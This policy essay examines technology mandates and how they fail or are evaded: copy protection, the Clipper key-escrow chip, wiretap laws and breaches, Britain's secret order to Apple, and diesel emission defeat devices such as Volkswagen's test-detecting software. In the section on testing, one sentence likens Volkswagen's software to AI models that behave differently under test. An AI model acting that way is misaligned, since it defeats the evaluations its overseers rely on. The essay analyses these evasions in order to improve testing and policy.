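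Copy protection can fail even when almost no buyers can defeat it. Suppose a million people buy a film and only one in 100,000 can remove its protection. Ten people then have an unprotected copy, and any one of them can pass it to all the others. If the product were a car with a seat belt interlock, and the same share of owners could defeat it, only ten cars would lose the interlock. Instructions for disabling an interlock can spread too, but somebody still has to work on each car, so the interlock fails only when a bypass is easy enough for many owners.

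Tools for breaking copy protection can spread, just as copied films can. Biddle and colleagues call a system weak if it is "break-once, break everywhere", meaning that a method discovered on one machine works on all the others. DVD encryption was weak in this sense. A stronger design might give each player its own secrets, so that breaking one would not help anyone break another. But a film leaked from a single player would still be available to everyone.

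The Hollings bill tried to get around this by going after the machines that play copies. If every computer refused to play a marked film without a licence, the leaked copy would be useless. The Microsoft group gave several reasons for doubting this:

- People could probably alter a film enough to remove the mark without spoiling it.
- Every detector would need a secret key, usually the same one, and with millions of detectors in use somebody would extract it.
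- On an ordinary computer, users could replace a detector that was only a program.
- A detector built into the hardware would be harder to remove, but also harder to update once somebody had defeated it, and people expect to keep their hardware for years.

The argument depends on how easily people can share copies. If they could share only within small, isolated groups, even weak protection would work well, because each group would need its own expert to break it. Law can sometimes push sharing toward such groups. Napster, the first popular file-sharing service, kept a central index of songs, and its users left once courts made it remove copyrighted music. Later networks had no central index to shut down, but a few users supplied most of the files, which made them good targets for lawsuits.

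### Casual copying, early sales and streaming

Defenders of copy protection can reply that it never had to stop everybody. It may be enough to deter people who would copy a disc for a neighbour but wouldn't search for a pirated version, and to delay the first leak until after most sales.

DVDs give the reply some support. Programmers broke their encryption in 1999, yet Biddle and colleagues wrote that the discs had succeeded beyond the industry's wildest expectations. At the time, films were slow to download and cost only a few dollars to rent. The encryption may have deterred some casual copying, but slow connections, which were temporary, probably deterred more.

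The best evidence that copy protection can help by delaying piracy comes from computer games. William Volckmann (2024) studied games protected by a system called Denuvo, which pirates broke at different times after release. When they broke it in the first week, the publisher lost an estimated 20% of the game's revenue compared with a game that stayed protected. When it lasted at least twelve weeks, the loss was close to zero. A constraint that everyone expects to fail can evidently still be worth having if most of the revenue comes early.

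Copy protection made much less sense for music. Record companies had been selling unprotected compact discs since the 1980s, so pirates could already copy songs without breaking any protection, and adding it later could not delay them. Protecting the same songs in online shops mainly inconvenienced paying customers. The big record companies dropped this protection at different times between 2007 and 2009, which let Laurina Zhang (2018) compare albums with and without it. Removing it raised digital sales by about 10% overall and by about 30% for less popular albums, with no clear effect on the best sellers. This fits the Microsoft group's warning that a protected song is less attractive than a pirated one, and that sellers would have to compete on convenience and price.

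Economists still dispute how much harm file sharing did. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf (2007) found that downloads had almost no effect on album sales in 2002, but most other studies have found some loss. American revenue from recorded music fell from $14.6 billion in 1999 to about $7 billion in the mid-2010s, partly because people could buy single songs instead of whole albums.

Revenue then recovered as listeners took up streaming, which offers a huge catalogue for a monthly fee or with advertisements. By 2024, revenue had passed its 1999 level, though not after adjusting for inflation, and more than four-fifths of it came from streaming. Cheap mobile data and smartphones also helped, so copy protection was only one of many influences.

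These studies concern protection that companies chose for themselves, because none of the American mandates was properly tested on the devices that mattered most for copying. The 1992 Act did not cover computers, the video rule applied to a technology that was about to disappear, and the other two never took effect. A game publisher can remove a protection system after three months if it is no longer useful, and streaming services can often change their encryption through a software update. By contrast, if the law had required a detector in every television in 2005, each detector would have stayed there until the owner bought a new set.

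## Government access built into communications

A telephone network built for wiretapping works normally, and callers can't tell whether the police are listening. Few people therefore have a daily reason to resent the wiretapping equipment, as they would copy protection that stops their recorder from recording. They also couldn't remove the equipment, because it is in the telephone company's exchange. The main danger is that someone other than the police will use it.

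In the early 1990s the American government tried to secure access to communications in two ways. It offered the public an encryption chip with a spare key for the authorities, but this failed. It also ordered telephone companies to make their networks tappable, and they slowly complied.

### How Clipper worked

Encryption scrambles a message with a secret number, called a key, so that only someone with the right key can read it. In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt calls made on an ordinary telephone. Officials worried that criminals would use it to thwart wiretaps. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, hurriedly designed an alternative. The government persuaded AT&T to switch to it by agreeing to buy many of the devices, at over $1,000 each.

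The alternative was the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration announced in April 1993. It relied on key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of a key so that the authorities can decrypt messages. Denning and Smid describe the procedure in *Key Escrowing Today*. Smid managed the programme, and Denning had reviewed it as an outside expert.

1. The two callers pressed a button, and their devices agreed on a new key for that call, the session key.
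2. Each chip sent a "law enforcement access field". This held the session key, encrypted with a second key that belonged to that chip alone, together with the chip's serial number and a checksum. A third key, common to all the chips, encrypted the whole field.
3. The receiving chip tested the checksum and would not decrypt the call without a valid field.
4. The chips then encrypted the conversation with the session key.

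Anyone tapping the line would record the scrambled call and an encrypted copy of the session key used to scramble it. Police had a decoder that could remove the outer layer of encryption and read the chip's serial number. They then had to show the Treasury and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that they had legal authority for the wiretap. Each agency held one component of the chip's own key. The decoder combined the two components, recovered the session key and decrypted the call.

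Each component was as long as the key itself. To split the binary key 1011, for example, a computer could pick a random number of the same length, say 0110. It would then write a 1 wherever the two numbers differ and a 0 wherever they match, which gives 1101. One agency keeps 0110 and the other 1101. Comparing those two numbers in the same way gives 1011 again, but either one alone could belong to any possible key. The real keys had 80 binary digits, so a corrupt official at one agency could learn nothing useful.

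Each chip had its own key, which never changed. Once the agencies released it, the key could decrypt any recorded call from that device, including calls made outside the period the court had approved. Police were supposed to erase the key when their authority expired. When a commenter raised this risk, NIST replied that such procedures were outside the scope of the technical standard.

Seat belt interlocks and V-chips were mandated, but NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) called the use of Clipper "totally voluntary", even for federal agencies. The government promoted Clipper through its own purchases and export rules. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) promised a first order of several thousand devices. Companies needed a special licence to export strong encryption, which American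 law classed as a munition, but most foreign customers would be able to buy Clipper products after an initial review. Many companies made only one version of a product for all markets, so the export rules also affected what Americans could buy.

The NSA kept the encryption method secret so that nobody could build a compatible phone without the escrow. Film studios later used anti-circumvention law for a similar purpose.

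### Why the government gave up

*Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) reports that only two of the 320 public comments on the proposal were favourable. The total overstates the number of independent responses, because one group, EFF, had collected 225 of the comments. But a poll in March 1994, after the government had adopted the standard, also found that 80% of Americans opposed it.

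That spring Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that a user could defeat the escrow and keep the encryption's full protection. Kehl and colleagues call this the "final death blow", and Blaze also wrote in a later blog post that the government abandoned the chip because of technical flaws. But in 2011 he wrote that key escrow would probably have failed anyway. Ordinary software was becoming able to encrypt for almost nothing, while Clipper required an expensive chip.

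Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer from 1992 to 1994, wrote in *Encryption*, a 2015 column for The Volokh Conspiracy, that the flaw did not let anyone listen to Clipper users and that reporters had wrongly described it as a hole in users' security. Baker is right, and Blaze's paper had said the same. NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* had already argued in 1994 that Blaze's method was of little use on live calls, and that anyone avoiding a wiretap would choose something simpler, such as a phone without escrow. This was a reasonable defence of the chip's engineers, but it conceded that suspects could easily avoid Clipper.

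The cryptographer Matthew Green replied to Baker in *A history of backdoors*. He agreed that Blaze had not exposed anyone's calls, but argued that this hardly mattered because Clipper was built to give police access. Once that access looked unreliable, neither the police nor the public had a reason to trust the design.

Part of the disagreement is about what ended and when. The chip project was over by about 1996, but the administration kept promoting escrow for software, under the name "key recovery", until late 1997. *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, by Jarvis and Martin, draws on interviews with eleven people from both sides about why the effort stopped. None gave Blaze's paper as the decisive reason, and most put more weight on technology companies' fear of losing foreign customers. Bruce McConnell, who had co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, called industry "the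 biggest factor".

The companies had some evidence, including a trade group's 1993 count of 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones on the world market. A foreign buyer, such as a German bank, had an obvious reason not to buy a product whose keys the US government held. In 1997 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse key escrow, and the European Commission rejected it.

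Baker agrees that this argument did much to end the policy but doubts that it was true. The keys for products sold in Turkey, for instance, could have stayed in Turkey, subject to Turkish courts. Nobody tried this arrangement, which might have reassured the Turkish government more than Turkish customers.

Public opposition probably helped mainly by supporting the companies. Baker thinks privacy groups would not have won alone but are formidable alongside Silicon Valley. Richard George, a former NSA technical director, disagreed with most of the others and mainly credited court rulings against the export rules and the wider protest over privacy.

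Conflict between Congress and the White House explains less about why the policy ended. A 2003 study argued that Congress would have ended it if the administration hadn't, but none of the encryption bills of the 1990s passed, and the people interviewed did not consider the deadlock decisive. Their accounts may be unreliable, since they were speaking more than twenty years after the events and several had reputations to defend. Still, Blaze's discovery probably hastened the end of the Clipper chip, and foreign competition probably ended the wider policy.

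In September 1999 the White House announced that it would drop nearly all export limits on encryption sold to the public. The government did not formally withdraw the Clipper standard until 2015, according to NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994).

### A wiretap law for telephone companies

In October 1994, a few months after Blaze's discovery, Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA). The FBI feared that digital exchanges would make traditional wiretaps impossible. Under CALEA, a telephone company must be able to isolate one customer's calls and the numbers involved, and deliver both to the police without the customer noticing. The police still need a court order or other legal authority, and a company employee has to switch on the tap. A court can fine a company that doesn't comply up to $10,000 a day.

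The law exempts private networks and "information services" such as email. It also doesn't let the police dictate the design of equipment or forbid a new service. Most importantly, a company doesn't have to decrypt a customer's messages unless it provided the encryption and has the information needed to undo it, so the law leaves out what Clipper was supposed to control. Kehl and colleagues quote the legislative history, which states that companies may offer encryption they can't undo.

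Compliance was slow, even though Congress set aside $500 million to modify older equipment. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's audit *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006) reported FBI estimates that, after ten years and more than $450 million, the required software was active on only 10 to 20% of landline switches, about half of the mobile switches from before 1995, and 90% of the newer mobile ones. These figures probably understate the benefit to the police, because the FBI had paid first for switches where it most wanted wiretaps. In 2007 Congress took back over $40 million, which ended the FBI's plans to pay more landline companies, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*.

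In 2005, after a petition from the Justice Department and two of its agencies, the FCC extended the law to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that connect with ordinary phone numbers.

Telephone companies were much easier to regulate than software makers. They were relatively few, needed licences, and couldn't move their exchanges abroad. A local company in Ohio didn't have to worry about losing customers to one in Germany. Customers noticed no difference in their calls, and the government paid for much of the early work.

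Anybody with the skill can write encryption software, and copies cost nothing. The programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free program called PGP in the early 1990s, and it soon spread around the world despite the export rules. Customs officials investigated, but prosecutors dropped the matter in 1996. Jarvis and Martin describe a book of encryption methods that sold over 1,500 copies abroad, while the State Department refused to allow the export of a disk containing the program code printed in it. In 1996 a federal judge in California ruled that such code was speech protected by the Constitution. Congress didn't face that problem when it regulated telephone exchanges.

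### Athens and Salt Typhoon

The best-known abuse of a built-in wiretap took place in Greece. From about August 2004 to March 2005, someone tapped the mobile phones of more than a hundred people, including Prime Minister Kostas Karamanlis, several ministers and senior officials.

Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis reconstructed the case in *The Athens Affair* (2007). All the victims were customers of Vodafone Greece, which used exchanges from the Swedish company Ericsson. Ericsson offered a wiretapping feature because police in many countries needed one. Vodafone had not bought the program for managing lawful taps, but a routine update had installed the underlying function that copied calls. The intruders added hidden software that used this function to send copies of the victims' calls to prepaid phones. Because Vodafone lacked the management program, which would have kept a record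 of taps, its engineers had no list to check.

Vodafone learned of the intrusion only after a change to the hidden software disrupted some customers' text messages. A Greek regulator later fined the company €76 million. In 2015 Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for a former official at the American embassy.

The intruders were highly skilled and might have succeeded without the built-in wiretap function, but they would have had to write the code to copy calls themselves. The wiretap system put Greek customers at risk even though the Greek police could not use it.

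A much larger intrusion came to light in the United States in autumn 2024. Hackers working for China, whom Microsoft named Salt Typhoon, had broken into at least nine American telecommunications companies. They stole call records and listened in on some people involved in politics and government. The FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency said the hackers had also copied information about court-ordered surveillance. That information could reveal which suspected Chinese agents the FBI was watching.

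Salt Typhoon is weaker evidence against wiretap mandates than commentators often suggest. The hackers got in largely through ordinary weaknesses, such as unpatched routers, and there is no public evidence that they used the CALEA systems to listen to calls. They could have stolen call records from a network with no wiretap equipment. But the case shows that a hostile government considered the surveillance systems worth reaching, and that large companies with decades of experience had failed to keep it out.

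The cybersecurity agency then advised senior officials and politicians to use end-to-end encrypted messaging, in which only the people in the conversation hold the decryption keys. In January 2025 the FCC ruled that CALEA requires companies to secure their networks against intruders, but withdrew the ruling that November, after a change of leadership.

### Britain's order to Apple

British law goes further than CALEA. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the government can give a company a "technical capability notice", a secret order to change its service so that the company can help with surveillance. In early 2025 newspapers reported that Apple had received one.

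The order concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that encrypts most of what a customer stores on Apple's servers. The keys stay on the customer's devices, so Apple can't read the data even if a judge orders it to. In February 2025 Apple withdrew the feature in Britain. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, writes that Apple seems in effect to have complied by doing so. Without the feature, police with a warrant can get data that Apple can read, but a thief who breaks into Apple's servers may be able to read it too.

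Apple challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases about surveillance. The tribunal's judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), recount what followed. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the American intelligence chief, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. The Financial Times reported in October that Britain had issued a new order in September, covering only British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026.

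The government refused throughout to confirm that any notice existed. On 19 November 2026 the tribunal ruled that the government had given Apple one and could no longer keep that secret. *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the judges' remark that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew. Schneier (2026) reacted similarly in *UK Forced to Admit it Served Apple with a Secret Decryption Order*. The tribunal has not yet decided whether the order is lawful. It expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027, together with a challenge by campaign groups, described in Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers*.

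Secrecy protects a mandate from the kind of reaction that ended the seat belt interlock, since people can't complain about an order they haven't heard of. That protection didn't last long in this case, because millions of customers could see that a feature had disappeared.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a different kind of access, which European Union governments have been arguing about since. Under the proposed law, authorities could order messaging services, including encrypted ones, to look for images of child abuse. A provider that can't read messages would have to search on the customer's phone before encryption, using a program that compares a digital fingerprint of each picture with a list of known illegal ones. The police would not need a key, but the search would require a scanner on every customer's phone, and whoever controlled the list could add other material to it.

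The European Parliament voted in 2023 to leave end-to-end encrypted messages out of the law. In November 2025 the member states also dropped compulsory scanning and agreed to negotiate with the Parliament from a version that would keep scanning voluntary. The Commission still seeks wider access. Its June 2025 plan for police access to data includes a study of technical options for encrypted data in 2026 and better decryption tools for Europol, the EU's police agency, from 2030.

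### The case for access and the case against

The argument for requiring access has four main premises:

1. Police sometimes need the contents of messages to solve or prevent serious crimes.
2. A judge can authorise the search of a home, a parcel or a car, and messages should be no different.
3. If a company has no key, the judge's order to hand over the messages achieves nothing.
4. Engineers can build a form of access whose risks are acceptable.

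Few people deny that police need access to some messages, but people disagree about how often encryption stops an investigation. Blaze noted that, according to official statistics, American police encountered encryption in only six of 3,194 wiretaps in 2010, and it never kept them from getting the evidence. Phones and messaging apps have since begun to encrypt by default. By 2019, the same statistics listed about 3,200 wiretaps, including more than 400 that investigators couldn't decrypt. Investigators can sometimes break into a suspect's phone instead, as the FBI reportedly did with outside help in 2016, but this is expensive and doesn't always work.

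The British government defended its order to Apple by comparing the access it wanted with searches of homes, parcels and cars. The comparison supports a judge's authority to approve the access, but it supports the method less well. Police with a search warrant force one door, and don't need every householder to have given the authorities a key beforehand. But CALEA already requires a wiretap function in telephone exchanges that serve everybody, and most Americans seem to accept it.

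The main disagreement is whether the risks are acceptable. Baker points out that every new feature in a program may add a security flaw, yet nobody tells companies to stop adding features. Companies test the code and fix the flaws they find, and Baker argues they could do the same for police access. Some companies want the government to produce a safe design first, and Baker compares them to a power company that refuses to cut pollution until regulators design a cleaner plant. This is the usual argument for a technology-forcing law, and it is a good answer to anyone who thinks no additional risk could be justified.

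Security researchers mostly make a more specific argument, that access for one party becomes access for others:

1. Police access requires a key or a function that can open many people's communications.
2. Foreign spies and criminals will therefore try much harder to get it than to break into one person's phone.
3. Nobody can be confident of keeping them out for as long as the system is in use.
4. Suspects can move to a service without police access, so ordinary users carry most of the risk.

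The Athens and Salt Typhoon cases support the claim that spies will try to exploit built-in access. They are weaker evidence about how often spies succeed, because a wiretap system that nobody has abused doesn't make the news. The claim that suspects will switch services is probably overstated. Martin mentions a 2018 essay in which two officials from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued that criminals would not simply switch once they knew about the access. Many criminals are careless, but the most dangerous ones may be the most likely to switch.

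The number of people harmed by built-in access depends heavily on the chance of a breach, as an invented example shows. Suppose ten million people use a service, police gain useful evidence from 1,000 of them a year, and an intruder has a 1% chance each year of stealing all the keys. On average, this exposes 100,000 people a year, or 100 for every useful search. If the chance is one in 10,000, the average falls to one person per useful search. Nobody knows the real chance of a breach. Clipper's designers tried to keep it low by splitting the keys and storing them on disks in safes, but that would be harder for a service that answers thousands of requests a year. The same uncertainty would affect other official channels into a product, including some designs for location checks in AI chips.

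A small yearly risk also adds up. At 1% a year, the chance of at least one breach in twenty years is about 18%. Green describes a weakness that lasted about that long. Until 2000, American export rules led companies to include deliberately weak encryption in web software. Programmers left it in after the rules changed, and in 2015 researchers found that an attacker could force modern connections to use it. About a third of secure websites were vulnerable, including the NSA's site and the FBI's tip page. Legislators who require access should therefore also set a date for removing the mechanism once it is no longer needed.

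## Emission controls and the defeat of tests

Emission controls protect everyone near a road, but the vehicle's owner pays for them. They don't make a truck faster or cheaper to run, and the driver can't tell while driving whether they are working. Manufacturers therefore win few customers by fitting better ones. They are mainly concerned with passing an official laboratory test, whose procedure they know in advance. In the United States, manufacturers have cheated on the test and owners have removed the controls, both on a large scale.

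### How a diesel cleans its exhaust

The main pollutants from a diesel engine are soot and nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that form when nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine in the heat of the cylinders. NOx harms the lungs and helps form smog. Hotter combustion gets more work out of the fuel but also produces more NOx, so reducing NOx inside the engine usually lowers fuel economy.

A modern diesel pickup cleans its exhaust in several steps. A valve first sends some exhaust back into the cylinders, which lowers their temperature so that less NOx forms. A filter then traps soot, and the engine burns it off from time to time. Finally, a nozzle sprays a mixture of urea and water, called diesel exhaust fluid, into the hot exhaust. The urea breaks down into ammonia, which reacts with the NOx on a catalyst to form nitrogen and water. Some models use no fluid and instead store the NOx in a trap,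 which the engine clears by burning extra fuel.

All this equipment gives the owner more to maintain. Filters clog, valves foul and the fluid runs out. The engine's software controls most of this equipment and can turn it down without leaving anything for a mechanic to see.

### Truck engines that were clean only in town

In the 1990s the American emissions test for truck engines lasted 20 minutes and, as Heavy Duty Trucking reported, simulated stop-and-go city driving. But long-distance trucks spend most of their time cruising. According to DieselNet, a reference site on diesel engines, the engines' software switched on the highway to a mode that saved fuel but produced more NOx.

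The Justice Department's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998) accused seven manufacturers, which together held 95% of the American market, of selling 1.3 million such engines. On the highway, the engines emitted up to three times the legal limit. The department estimated the excess at 1.3 million tons of NOx in 1998 alone, or 6% of the total from the country's cars, trucks and industry.

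Steady cruising was a good enough sign that no test was under way, so these engines didn't need to recognise the test itself. General Motors had settled a similar case in 1995 involving 500,000 Cadillacs. The official test was run with the climate control off, and the cars produced extra carbon monoxide when it was on.

The engine makers denied breaking the law and said that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had known about their designs, according to Transport Topics' *Diesel Engine Makers Say EPA Knew About Designs and Test*. The EPA had made its test easy to get around by including so little highway driving. But the law banned devices that defeat emission controls, whether or not the test could detect them.

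The companies agreed to spend more than $1 billion, most of it on making their engines cleaner. The civil penalty of $83.4 million was a record at the time but came to only about $64 per engine. The companies also had to meet the 2004 emission standards 15 months early and pass additional tests designed to expose defeat devices. As part of the settlement, a team at West Virginia University developed portable instruments that could measure a truck's exhaust on the road.

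### Volkswagen

Volkswagen's software went further and identified the test itself. In a laboratory, the car stands on rollers while a driver follows a published pattern of speeds. The wheels turn, but the steering wheel hardly moves. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the official notice of violation, which lists the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had run and the barometric pressure among the software's inputs. If these inputs matched a test, the car ran its full emission controls. Otherwise it used different instructions and emitted far more NOx.

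If the software misclassified an ordinary trip as a test, the car ran clean for a while and nobody noticed. The designers could therefore make it switch to the dirty mode only when a test was almost certainly not under way, which made the software very hard to detect in a laboratory.

EPA's routine checks missed Volkswagen's software. The agency tested only a few dozen cars a year in its own laboratory and relied on manufacturers for most other testing of cars in use. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, uncovered the problem when it hired the West Virginia team to measure emissions from three diesel cars on American roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens passed in a California laboratory. A broken catalyst would have raised emissions there too, so the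 difference pointed to the software.

The results came out in 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulators tested them again and still found too much NOx. In September 2015, with the regulators refusing to approve its next diesel models, the company admitted that the cars had a second calibration meant to run only during certification tests, as DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports.

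EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts the American total at about 590,000 vehicles from the 2009 to 2016 model years. Vehicles with the smaller engine emitted up to 40 times the limit, and those with the larger engine up to nine times. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, plus $1.5 billion to settle civil claims, including customs fraud claims. The two payments came to about $7,300 per American vehicle, more than a hundred times the 1998 penalty per engine. Volkswagen also had to offer to buy back most of the cars.

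The 1998 penalty evidently didn't deter every company that paid it. Cummins, one of the seven, later had to replace the engine software in hundreds of thousands of Ram pickups under a settlement worth more than $2 billion, according to AI Analytics' *Cummins*, a copy of an EPA case summary. The first of those trucks dated from the 2013 model year, before anyone had caught Volkswagen, so we can't use the case to judge whether the larger penalty works better.

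### Testing on real roads

European regulators had been preparing a road test before the scandal. It became compulsory for new car models in September 2017 and for all new cars two years later. A technician attaches portable instruments to the exhaust and drives for 90 to 120 minutes in ordinary traffic, with roughly equal distances in town, on country roads and on motorways. Traffic lights and other drivers make every trip different, so there is no fixed pattern of speeds for the software to detect.

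At first, cars could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit in this road test. For a diesel, that meant 168 milligrams of NOx per kilometre instead of 80. Part of the extra allowance covered the lower precision of portable instruments, and the rest gave manufacturers time to improve their cars. Regulators later cut the road limit to 114 milligrams and then to 88. Roadside measurements have since found much less NOx from diesels approved under this test than from earlier models that had met the 80-milligram limit only in the laboratory.

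Even a road test is valid only within set ranges of temperature, altitude and driving style, and a manufacturer can design a car to run clean only within those ranges. Several European manufacturers had already done something similar with software that reduced exhaust recirculation in cold or hot weather. They defended it under an exception in European law for protecting the engine. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice considered Volkswagen software that ran recirculation fully only between 15 and 33°C. It ruled that the exception could not cover a device that would have to operate for most of the year under normal driving conditions.

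Volkswagen and the truck engine makers of the 1990s exploited different weaknesses in testing. Unpredictable tests are harder for a product to detect, and detection is also a concern with AI models that behave differently under test. But a random test that never includes highway driving would still miss an engine that pollutes only on the highway. To catch both, regulators need unpredictable tests that cover the full range of normal use. The European accuracy test for speed assistance also has a coverage problem, because it gives little weight to the short stretches where the speed limit changes.

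It also helps if someone other than the regulator can run the test. The West Virginia researchers could rent or borrow diesel cars, fit their own instruments and drive wherever they liked, without Volkswagen's permission or source code.

### Half a million altered pickups

Road tests of new models can't stop owners from removing the emission controls later. Unlike the federal rule on safety equipment, the Clean Air Act covers owners who work on their own trucks, because it forbids anyone to knowingly remove the controls. But removal is popular among owners of large diesel pickups. Those who do it usually replace the filter and catalyst with a hollow pipe and install a "delete tune", a program that lets the engine run without those parts and keeps the warning light off.

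EPA's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) estimated the number of such trucks from evidence collected in the agency's investigations. The agency counted sales of delete tunes from 2009 to 2019 and assumed that each sale meant one altered truck, which is reasonable because sellers typically lock each copy to a single vehicle's identification number. It confirmed 352,109 trucks from these records.

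For many products, EPA had sales records from only some of the distributors. It assumed that these records covered 25%, 50% or 75% of all sales, depending on how many other distributors offered the product, and scaled up its count of trucks accordingly. This raised the estimate to 557,478 trucks, about 15% of the pickups in this class that had left the factory with such controls.

More than a third of that total therefore rests on rough guesses about market share. But EPA also left out 12 product lines for which it had no sales data, and it did not count trucks whose owners had changed the software but kept the hardware. The agency warned that the figure was not a national estimate. It is best read as evidence that several hundred thousand owners had removed the controls, probably between a tenth and a fifth of those who could have.

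In EPA's tests, these trucks emitted 30 to 300 times as much NOx and 15 to 40 times as much soot as they did with working controls. Over the rest of the trucks' lives, EPA expected them to emit an extra 570,000 tons of NOx and 5,000 tons of soot. The newest trucks accounted for most of this because they had been the cleanest before they were altered. Each altered truck with a urea system would add about 1.6 tons of NOx, compared with 0.23 tons for one from 2003 to 2006.

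The Drive's *EPA Finds Rolling Coal Is Making Pollution Worse in America* quotes Drew Kodjak, head of the group that commissioned the Volkswagen tests, calling the problem "far more alarming and widespread than the Volkswagen scandal". Kodjak was right that each truck pollutes far more than each Volkswagen, but the problem wasn't more widespread. Similar numbers of vehicles were involved in the United States, and Volkswagen had sold millions more cars elsewhere. Barrett and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the smaller Volkswagens had by then emitted about 37,000 tonnes of excess NOx in the United States.

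### Prosecuting the sellers

EPA can't inspect every pickup, so it has mainly pursued the companies that make and sell the tunes and parts. By late 2020 it had resolved more than 70 civil cases involving over a million devices. The maximum civil penalty was then $4,819 per device and $48,192 per vehicle that a manufacturer or dealer altered. Federal prosecutors also brought criminal cases, and National Law Review's *DOJ Curbs Criminal Prosecutions for Motor Vehicle Tampering* (2026) notes that these increased during President Trump's first term.

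Policy changed in Trump's second term. In November 2025 he pardoned Troy Lake, a Wyoming mechanic who had spent seven months in prison for disabling the emission controls on diesel trucks. In January 2026 Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche told prosecutors to drop all pending criminal cases over the sale of devices that disable these controls and to bring no new ones. CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating* reports that this could affect more than a dozen cases and over 20 investigations.

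The legal argument concerns the onboard diagnostic system, the software that monitors the emission controls and switches on the warning light. A defendant appealing her conviction argued that the Clean Air Act did not require anyone to maintain this system, so tampering with it could only be a civil offence. Blanche adopted that theory before the appeals court had ruled on it. Career lawyers at EPA disagreed in an internal memo, arguing that Congress wanted vehicles to stay clean in everyday use, not just when new.

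The change has also helped sellers who had already been convicted. Sidley (2026), the law firm for Rudy's Performance Parts, announced in March that a court had ended the company's probation early and cancelled its unpaid criminal fines. Fleet Maintenance's *DOJ won't pursue jail time for diesel deleting* points out that civil penalties remain. These could still ruin a company that sold thousands of devices, so the deterrent now depends on how many civil cases EPA brings.

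### Engines that lose power on purpose

Urea systems need a second built-in constraint to protect the first. Without it, a driver could stop buying the fluid, and the truck would run normally while emitting far more NOx. In what engineers call a derate, the software therefore cuts the engine's power, and eventually the truck's speed, if the fluid runs out or a sensor detects a fault.

Farmers and truckers complain that derates often result from faulty equipment rather than anything they did. If a tractor loses power during the harvest, its owner can lose days of work, and a truck that suddenly slows on a highway is dangerous. Such derates are false blocks, much like the false alarms that turned steamboat engineers against the Evans guard.

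EPA (2026) describes how the agency responded. In August 2025 it asked manufacturers to revise their software so that, for example, a tractor would keep working for up to 100 hours after a fault instead of four. Manufacturers have since made the new software available for more than a million engines. In February 2026 EPA demanded failure data from the 14 largest manufacturers. After a preliminary review, it told them in March that they could remove the fluid-quality sensor and measure NOx in the exhaust instead. This is a sensible change because it measures the emissions that the law limits and removes a part that had been causing false alarms.

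In July the agency went much further, proposing to abolish derates on new engines and replace them with lights or sounds (EPA, 2026). It is also considering whether to let manufacturers do the same for existing vehicles. Domonoske (2026) reports in *EPA proposes weakening heavy-duty truck pollution rules* that truckers welcomed the proposal and environmental groups denounced it. Clark (2026) notes in *What fleets need to know about EPA's proposed 2027 NOx rule changes* that the final rule had not appeared by mid-November.

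The main objection to the proposal is that owners could ignore the warning and drive without the fluid, with no need for an illegal tune. NRDC's *Coalition Comments on EPA's Proposed Repeal of Heavy-Duty Truck Pollution Standards* (2026) warns that NOx emissions can be up to 100 times higher without the fluid. Congress took a similar step in 1974, when it replaced a seat belt interlock with a short buzzer that drivers ignored. A longer grace period and better sensors would address most complaints about breakdowns and still make owners refill the tank eventually.

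Fewer derates might persuade some owners to keep their emission controls, but EPA's 2020 figures suggest the effect would be limited. About 63% of the altered pickups were models without a urea system, so their owners can't have been avoiding fluid-related derates. Roughly half of all removals happened by the time the truck was three years old, when many repairs would still have been under warranty. Clogged filters and lost working time may explain some of these early removals, but the agency also lists the desire for more power, better fuel economy or a customised truck as motives.

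### How much of the benefit survived

Diesel pickups have still become much cleaner. According to the EPA, a modern one emits 0.2 grams of NOx per mile, about a fiftieth of what was standard in the 1980s, and manufacturers more than doubled the trucks' power over the same period.

Removing emission controls reverses part of that gain. As a rough estimate, if 85% of trucks emit 0.2 grams per mile and the other 15%, without controls, emit 9 grams (the middle of the range EPA measured), the average is 0.85 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 9 = 1.52 grams. That is more than seven times what it would be if nobody removed the controls, but still about 85% below the 1980s level of 10 grams. If only confirmed removals are counted, about 9% of trucks, the reduction is 90%. Both reductions are somewhat overstated, because older trucks emit more than 0.2 grams even with their controls intact.

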